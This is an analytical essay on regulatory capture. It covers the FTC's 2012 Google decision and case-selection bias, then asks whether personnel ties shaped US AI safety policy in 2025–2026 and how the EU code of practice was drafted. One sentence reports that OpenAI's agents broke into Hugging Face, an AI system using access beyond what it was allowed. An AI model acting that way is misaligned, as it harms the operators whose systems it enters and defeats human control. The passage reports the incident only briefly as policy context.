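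The FTC's lawyers wanted to sue Google over some of its conduct. In their memo of 8 August 2012, they argued that Google's exclusive agreements to supply search results and advertising to other websites were illegal because they denied rivals the scale they needed (FTC, 2012). They also wanted to block future deals that would make Google the only search provider on mobile phones, according to EPIC's *Records Show FTC Botched Google Antitrust Investigation* (2021). But they didn't recommend suing over the best-known complaint, that Google favoured its own services in search results.

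In January 2013 all five FTC commissioners voted to close the inquiry into Google's search business, and Google made some voluntary commitments. The public didn't learn of the lawyers' advice until 2015, when the FTC accidentally sent every other page of the memo to the Wall Street Journal in response to a freedom of information request. Politico published the full text in 2021, along with other staff papers.

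Google and its critics have described the vote so differently partly because they discuss different issues. In *The 2012 FTC staff papers* (Lipscomb 2021), a Google lawyer emphasises the commissioners' unanimous view that changes to the design of search had probably benefited consumers. In their memo, the FTC's lawyers mostly agreed that there was no case to bring on that point. The commissioners' decision on the contracts, where they rejected the lawyers' advice, was more controversial.

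Disagreement inside the FTC offers one explanation for its decision not to sue Google that doesn't involve the company's ties. The agency's economists opposed a suit, partly because phones accounted for only about 8% of the market. The software engineer Dan Luu, who compared the memos, found that the economists generally didn't engage with the lawyers' numbers. They also badly underestimated how important mobile search would become. The commissioners could therefore have made a poor decision by trusting the wrong staff. Manne and Auer (2021), in *The FTC Did Not ‘Fumble the Future’ in Its Google Search Investigation*, defend the decision even against that criticism.

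In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through contracts that made it the default on phones and web browsers. The ruling supports the FTC lawyers' judgement. But it came after another 11 years of evidence and doesn't show why the commissioners disagreed with them in 2013.

The count of 258 moves is also poor evidence about the vote. It includes moves involving the White House, but the FTC is an independent commission. It also includes moves after January 2013 and moves involving campaigns or congressional offices that had no part in the case. A better study would count moves between Google and the FTC before the vote, then check how the FTC treated other companies with as many former employees at the commission.

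Google's competitors had reasons to publicise these ties. Microsoft was Google's main rival in search, and EPIC notes that Amazon and Facebook privately pressed the FTC to act. The Google Transparency Project belongs to the Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit that refused to name its donors. In August 2016, Fortune (2016) reported that Oracle, which was suing Google over copyright, had admitted being one of the funders, and that Microsoft had denied in April that it was a donor.

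Others can check the names and dates in the count, so Oracle's funding doesn't make it wrong, but that funding probably explains why the group counted Google's moves and not Oracle's. Without figures for similar companies, nobody can tell whether 258 moves is unusually high. Campaign for Accountability's *CfA Calls on White House to Enforce Ethics Rules* (2016) sets out the group's later complaint that former Google executives in the White House had met their old colleagues. This complaint is more useful because it concerns named officials and dated meetings that the ethics rules might have covered.

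### What separated the cases

| | Nuclear power | FM radio | Airlines | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could overrule the regulator? | One committee of Congress, and the courts | Congress, which deferred to the FCC | Two presidents and several committees | Other antitrust enforcers, later |
| What was secret? | Test results, for several months | Some of the wartime data | Little that mattered | The staff's advice, until 2015 |
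| Did companies disagree? | Mostly not | Yes, and RCA lost | Yes, and most airlines lost | Yes, and Google's rivals lost |
| Was there a shock? | Failed cooling tests, then an oil crisis | No | High inflation | No |
| What happened to the regulator? | Congress split it | It kept its powers | Congress abolished it | It kept its powers |

Disagreement among companies doesn't by itself explain the outcomes, because both RCA and Google's rivals argued hard and lost. But the disagreement did give outsiders information. Zenith published field tests, and airlines outside the CAB's control proved that low fares were possible. The nuclear companies agreed with one another on most safety questions, so the best evidence against the AEC's position came from scientists in its own laboratories.

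Secrecy helped the AEC and the FTC avoid criticism for a while, but it damaged the AEC when the results came out. Walker thinks the cooling problem was serious but solvable, and that hiding it turned a technical question into a public relations disaster.

Each regulator that lost its powers faced both a shock and politicians ready to use it. That is a plausible explanation, but four cases are too few to test it. Four yes-or-no factors can combine in 16 ways, so the cases leave out at least 12 combinations. A fifth factor, such as the growth of distrust in government after the Vietnam War, might explain the nuclear and airline outcomes equally well.

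### Choosing cases by their outcome

The more basic problem is that these well-known cases are unlikely to be representative. People study nuclear power, FM and Google because they suspect that companies had too much influence, and airlines because the regulator's closeness to companies ended dramatically. Similar circles that made sensible decisions rarely attract historians or lead to leaked memos and Senate hearings.

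Suppose regulators make 1,000 decisions, 400 in small circles with close ties to industry and 600 elsewhere. If 10% in each group harm the public, there are 40 harmful decisions in the close circles and 60 elsewhere, so the ties make no difference to the rate of harm. An author who collects suspected cases of capture will probably find the 40 and overlook the 60, which don't raise suspicion, so every case collected will involve close ties.

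| | Decisions | Harmful, if ties make no difference | Harmful, if ties double the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close ties to industry | 400 | 40 | 80 |
| No close ties | 600 | 60 | 60 |
| Share of the book's cases with close ties | | 100% | 100% |

Even if ties doubled the risk of a harmful decision, a reader couldn't tell from a book that covers only harmful decisions involving ties. To estimate the effect, a researcher also needs decisions that turned out well and harmful decisions made without ties. The Pujo inquiry of 1912–13 made a related mistake by starting from five banks that were already under suspicion.

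Famous cases can still disprove a general claim, but they don't show how often something happens. The airline case shows that close ties don't always protect an industry. RCA's opposition shows that a company that seems to benefit from a decision may not have wanted it. The nuclear case shows that an agency can neglect safety research to promote a technology, even when companies are more cautious than it is.

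Researchers could avoid the problem by choosing agencies for their structure instead of their reputation. For example, they could list every US agency that promoted and regulated the same industry after 1945, which would include the AEC and less notorious agencies. The Federal Maritime Board did both jobs for shipping until a reorganisation separated them in 1961. The Federal Aviation Administration had a duty to promote aviation until 1996, when Congress changed its mandate after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people. Researchers could then compare accident rates, research budgets and the strictness of rules before and after each change, using agencies that had always had one job as a comparison group. The list would probably be short. Crashes and scandals also prompted some of the changes, so safety might have improved afterwards even if the agency's structure had stayed the same.

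## Have personnel ties changed AI safety policy?

Several officials with industry ties left the US government in 2026 while the president stayed the same, which allows a before-and-after comparison that is rarely possible for older technologies. Policy on the most powerful models became stricter about two months after the best known of these officials, David Sacks, stepped down, but the White House's alarm at new models in the same months explains the change better than his exit does. There is stronger evidence that investors and executives changed the details of particular decisions.

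### Decisions and departures

The table lists the main US decisions since January 2025 and the departures between them. "Looser" means that AI developers or chip makers faced fewer limits afterwards, or that the White House dropped a planned limit.

| Date | Event | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes President Biden's AI order | Looser |
| April 2025 | The government requires a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Tighter |
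| May 2025 | The government withdraws Biden's last chip export rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | Looser |
| July 2025 | Trump lets Nvidia sell the H20 to China again | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump lets Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to China | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump orders the government to challenge state AI laws | Looser |
| March 2026 | The White House publishes a framework for a national AI law | Looser |
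| 26 March 2026 | Sacks leaves his post as adviser | |
| 21 May 2026 | Trump cancels the signing of an order on vetting new models | Looser |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs a weaker version | Tighter |
| June 2026 | Export controls stop Anthropic from releasing Mythos 5 and Fable | Tighter |
| Late June 2026 | The administration limits OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to partners it approves | Tighter |
| Late June 2026 | The administration lifts some of the controls on Anthropic | Looser |
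| End of June 2026 | Sriram Krishnan leaves the White House | |
| July 2026 | Chris Fall resigns from the government's AI testing centre | |
| 29 September 2026 | AI companies agree a pact with Trump | Unclear |
| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the "Super Intelligence Force" | Unclear |
| 6 November 2026 | Stephen Miller replaces Susie Wiles as chief of staff | |

Some of these labels are debatable. The Action Plan gave the testing centre more work on security risks, although most of the plan aimed to speed up AI. The June order counts as tighter because the government had no such review before, even though the review is voluntary. The table leaves out the framework that CBS News later reported because that framework carried out the June order.

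### Did policy tighten after the investors left?

One of the eight decisions made before Sacks left tightened policy, as did three of the five with a clear direction made afterwards. If the four tightenings had fallen at random among the 13 decisions, at least three would have landed in the later period about 12% of the time.

A researcher could lower the probability to 2.4% by counting the cancelled May order and the signed June order as one decision and excluding the April 2025 chip licence because it was aimed at China rather than at AI developers. Both choices are defensible, but anyone who makes them already knows which answer the choices favour. The decisions also weren't independent, and even a tiny probability couldn't show that Sacks's exit was the reason.

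Sacks's tie to the White House also weakened without ending. On the day Sacks left, Bose reported for Reuters that Sacks's new seat as co-chair of PCAST let him make recommendations on technology beyond AI, and that he planned to keep promoting the framework published the week before. His reported phone call to Trump in May suggests that he still had access. The comparison therefore measures what happened when Sacks lost an office, and probably understates what would have happened if he had also lost access.

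Holding office may still have mattered, because an adviser inside the White House can object to a draft while colleagues are writing it. In May, Sacks objected to a finished order, and Trump signed a version of it 12 days later.

Krishnan's departure does not fit the influence account well. Zakrzewski describes him in the Washington Post as a tech investor who shaped the administration's pro-industry policies (Zakrzewski, 2026, *Top Trump AI/Data Center adviser to leave the White House*). If he had been holding back stricter rules, they should have come after he left, but all three tightenings came in June, while he was still in his post. He announced his departure on 6 June, four days after Trump signed the order, so the policy change could have led him to leave. He gave no reason, according to the South China Morning Post, and he may have planned the move long before. Michael Kratsios,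 who had also come from industry, still ran the White House science office when policy tightened.

Fall's resignation is a more useful test of the expertise account because he led the centre that evaluates models. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). That looks like a loss of capacity, but the White House was also taking over the centre's staff. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The Associated Press then reported, in a story PBS News carried as *AP sources* (2026), that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

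Officials who move to the White House take their knowledge with them, so the government as a whole may have lost little expertise. The public lost more, because it can no longer read the centre's findings. The testers also became more dependent on the president's staff, and a search for industry connections would miss that tie.

### What else changed that spring?

The strongest rival explanation is that the models improved. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, attributes the reversal to powerful new systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. The decisions support this explanation. The June restrictions applied to named models rather than to every developer, as one would expect if officials were worried about what those models could do. The June order also focused on cybersecurity, the area where Mythos had caused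 most concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the order's main parts as AI cybersecurity, a voluntary framework for new models and the prosecution of cybercrime.

Capability doesn't fully explain the controls. In late June the administration eased its controls on Anthropic's most advanced model but kept Fable 5 blocked, without explaining why. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based". He argued that officials had dismissed the risks for so long that they hadn't hired the experts they needed. Khan has a political reason to criticise Trump's team, but his argument suggests that personnel ties affected policy indirectly. If investors in the White House helped make officials complacent in 2025, they may have contributed to the abrupt controls of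 2026.

Security incidents came too late to explain the June decisions. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the large technology outages happened in November. The break-in could still have affected policy in the autumn. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that by mid-September senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails.

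Public opinion probably mattered more as the November midterm elections approached. *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026) links the cancellation of a PCAST meeting, set for three days after the vote, to election results that went against AI. But cancelling a meeting is an easy way to avoid being seen with unpopular executives, and it doesn't change any rules. *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Trump signed the vetting order privately in June. He would more likely have held a ceremony if he had wanted credit from worried voters.

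Wiles is harder to classify. The Information reported that she coordinated AI policy for eight months. She was replaced in November, so she started around March, about when Sacks left. Her role is part of the effect of his departure if she took charge because his post was empty, but a separate cause that happened at the same time if she took charge because the new models alarmed her.

Even in the first case, the effect might have nothing to do with Sacks's investments. Any adviser's exit creates an opening for someone with different priorities. Wiles had industry connections of a different kind, from working for the lobbying firms Ballard Partners and Mercury. To separate the effect of a tie from the effect of a vacancy, a researcher would need to compare Sacks's exit with that of an equally senior adviser who had no industry ties.

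### Testing each decision

The timing makes it hard to tell whether a tie reflects influence, expertise or selection, but the decisions provide other clues. A campaign promise made before an official arrived suggests selection. A decision that benefits particular firms, especially over the objections of others, is more consistent with influence.

| Decision | Had Trump promised it? | Who gained most? | Did AI firms disagree? |
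|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking Biden's order, 2025 | Yes, in 2023 | Developers of the largest models | Little in public |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Only in general terms | The whole industry | Little in public |
| Chip sales to China, 2025 | No | Nvidia | Yes |
| Order against state AI laws, 2025 | No | Developers that state laws cover | Yes |
| Vetting order, 2026 | No | No firm in particular | Yes |
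| Limits on Anthropic and OpenAI models, 2026 | No | Possibly their rivals | Unclear |
| Pact with AI companies, 2026 | No | Unclear | Yes |

Selection explains the repeal of Biden's order well, because Trump would almost certainly have revoked it whoever advised him. He told a rally in Iowa in December 2023 that he would cancel it, a year before he chose Sacks, and the Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024. Investors who disliked the order had good reason to support him, which in turn gave him good reason to appoint them.

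Chip sales to China look like the strongest case of influence. Trump hadn't campaigned on them, Nvidia gained far more than anyone else, and Anthropic wanted tight controls. But Sacks was in office both when the government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and when Trump allowed them again in July, so his presence alone can't explain the reversal. Huang's meeting with Trump that July is a more plausible explanation.

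Trump also had his own reasons for agreeing. The government was negotiating with China over trade, and he asked for 25% of the revenue from H200 sales. Nvidia's access probably affected what he agreed to, but if he liked the terms, he might have accepted them from a company head he barely knew.

The December 2025 order on state laws is also a plausible case of influence. The White House was pursuing something the Senate had rejected in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and he gave Sacks's office a part in deciding which laws were too burdensome. Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for one national standard, while Anthropic had opposed the earlier ban, and the order favored Andreessen Horowitz's side, which had more allies in the White House.

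The case is weaker on who benefited. The order could help any company that state laws cover, including Anthropic. Sacks and Trump could also have sincerely supported national rules for a reason unrelated to anyone's investments, since 50 different sets of requirements would be expensive to follow. The expertise account adds little here, because whether states or Congress should regulate AI is more a political question than a technical one.

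The June 2026 limits on new models did not obviously benefit anyone closely tied to the White House. They hurt Anthropic, which had ties to Biden's officials and the AI safety network, before they hurt OpenAI, whose co-founder Greg Brockman had helped fund the campaign against AI regulation. A critic could see favouritism in that order, but the unusual hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model is a simpler explanation. Two firms are too few to tell which explanation is right. Both companies ended up with restrictions, so political ties seem to have offered limited protection. A trade group representing some leading AI companies complained about "ad hoc" decisions and asked for a formal process.

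The clearest sign of direct influence is that Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the September pact. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation involving him. If both reports are right, someone outside the government supplied both the idea and the text. According to Stan, Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but didn't sign, so the draft didn't represent the whole industry. Zuckerberg's seat on PCAST seems to have mattered less than the dinner, and other company heads could have had a similar conversation without a formal post.

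### After October 2026

The new task force changed who was in charge of AI policy. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. Trump had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before he announced the task force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) reported that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would also lead wider discussions of technology and economic policy.

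Clayton came from law and finance, not venture capital. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and then the board of Apollo, an investment firm that lends to companies building data centres. His Apollo role could count as an industry tie, but it is older and less direct than Sacks's stakes in AI start-ups.

Power became more concentrated within the government at the same time. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Clayton also became acting national cyber director in late November. He then held three posts, which created three interlocks between government bodies. A former official told Sabin that the appointment could give Clayton more influence over cybersecurity, though the administration expected him to be acting director only until the Senate confirmed Kirsten Davies. A network study that recorded only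 ties to companies would show AI policy becoming less concentrated after Sacks and Krishnan left, even though more of it came to depend on one person.

The change of chief of staff is another possible event study. *Trump replaces chief of staff Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller* (Pantazi, Caputo and Walker, 2026) reported it on 6 November. Two weeks later Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also left. According to *Top White House Cybersecurity Official Steps Down* (Cameron and Volz, 2026), colleagues saw him as close to Wiles, and he had played a major part in discussions of AI safety risks earlier in the year. Miller had reportedly pushed for him to go, arguing that he lacked the credentials for the job (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*).

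If Wiles and her allies were responsible for the stricter policy, it should loosen under Miller, but a month is too short to tell. The elections, the outages and both departures also fell within about three weeks, so even a sharp change would have several possible causes. Cairncross had already lost influence after Clayton's appointment in October, so his formal exit date is a poor guide to when his role ended.

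CISA, the agency that defends civilian government networks and helps protect critical infrastructure, may gain a new tie to industry. Trump nominated Mike LoSapio, Palantir's top security executive, to run it. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Axios that LoSapio lacked the independence the job needed, and a CISA spokesperson praised his technical expertise. If the Senate confirms him, researchers could check whether CISA's purchases or advice begin to favour Palantir over similar suppliers. Such a change would be easier to measure than an effect on a general safety rule.

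### What experts and public comments reveal about the channels

Interviews can provide some evidence of how companies reach officials, which decisions and dates can't show. The best set predates Trump's second term. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024. Most didn't think the industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI at that time, although many worried about how much influence it had.

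The interviews record informed opinion, and the method may have affected the answers. The first author showed each expert a table of mechanisms and asked which mattered most, so the experts may have overlooked mechanisms that weren't in the table. Wei and colleagues also didn't approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Those employees would know most about how their companies lobby but would also have the strongest reason to play it down.

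One expert thought that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus", because governments tend to defer to it. The decisions since 2025 only partly fit that idea. Nvidia got its chip sales and opponents of state laws got the order they wanted, even though Anthropic disagreed. Evidently, a company with the right access can still win when the industry is divided. The experts' worry that rules would be weak or absent describes 2025 better than June 2026.

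Written comments are easier to study than private conversations. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments to ten federal agencies on 40 proposed rules or requests for information about AI. They kept 2,664 after removing very short comments, mass campaigns and files without usable text, then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

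Tran and colleagues were testing for information capture, in which companies gain control over regulators through the volume and complexity of what they submit. In comments of the same length, universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

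The result is useful but narrow. Citations measure how well a comment documents its claims, while a company's most valuable knowledge may be an unpublished test result. The study also measures what agencies received, but not how the comments affected final rules. Earlier studies of other rules, which Tran and colleagues review, conflict on how much influence comments have. Susan Yackee and colleagues found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, but an analysis of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

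A company with good private access may also have little reason to write a well-referenced comment. Most of the important decisions in the timeline were presidential orders or export decisions, which don't require public comment. Comments are the best-documented channel of influence, but probably not the main one for AI safety policy.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union is a useful comparison because it published successive drafts of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The voluntary code explains how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, and 13 independent experts led the drafting. The first draft appeared in November 2024, the second that December, the third in March 2025 and the final version in July 2025, about two months late.

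Companies had better access than most other participants. The European Commission invited developers of general-purpose models to separate workshops with the experts leading the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that civil society groups had far fewer chances to speak. The imbalance existed before the code. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that 77% of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with the industry.

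The text changed in the direction companies wanted. Early drafts required developers to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third draft moved it to an optional list. Four risks stayed compulsory: cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Birhane and colleagues count the change as an example of industry influence.

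Changes in personnel can't explain why the text was weakened, because the working groups kept the same chairs from the first draft to the last. Industry access and politics are both plausible causes. In February 2025, between the second and third drafts, US Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, and the Commission was trying to cut red tape. The drafters also needed companies to sign, so they may have weakened the text to win signatures rather than to do former colleagues a favour.

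The same scrutiny applies to the AI safety network. Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy has funded, and the risks that developers must still assess are close to that network's priorities. A critic could therefore argue that safety funders got what they wanted while human-rights groups lost. But the largest developers had already promised to test for severe risks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so keeping those duties compulsory burdened them relatively little. The safety network and the developers may both have got what they wanted because their demands overlapped.

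OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code, but Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty.
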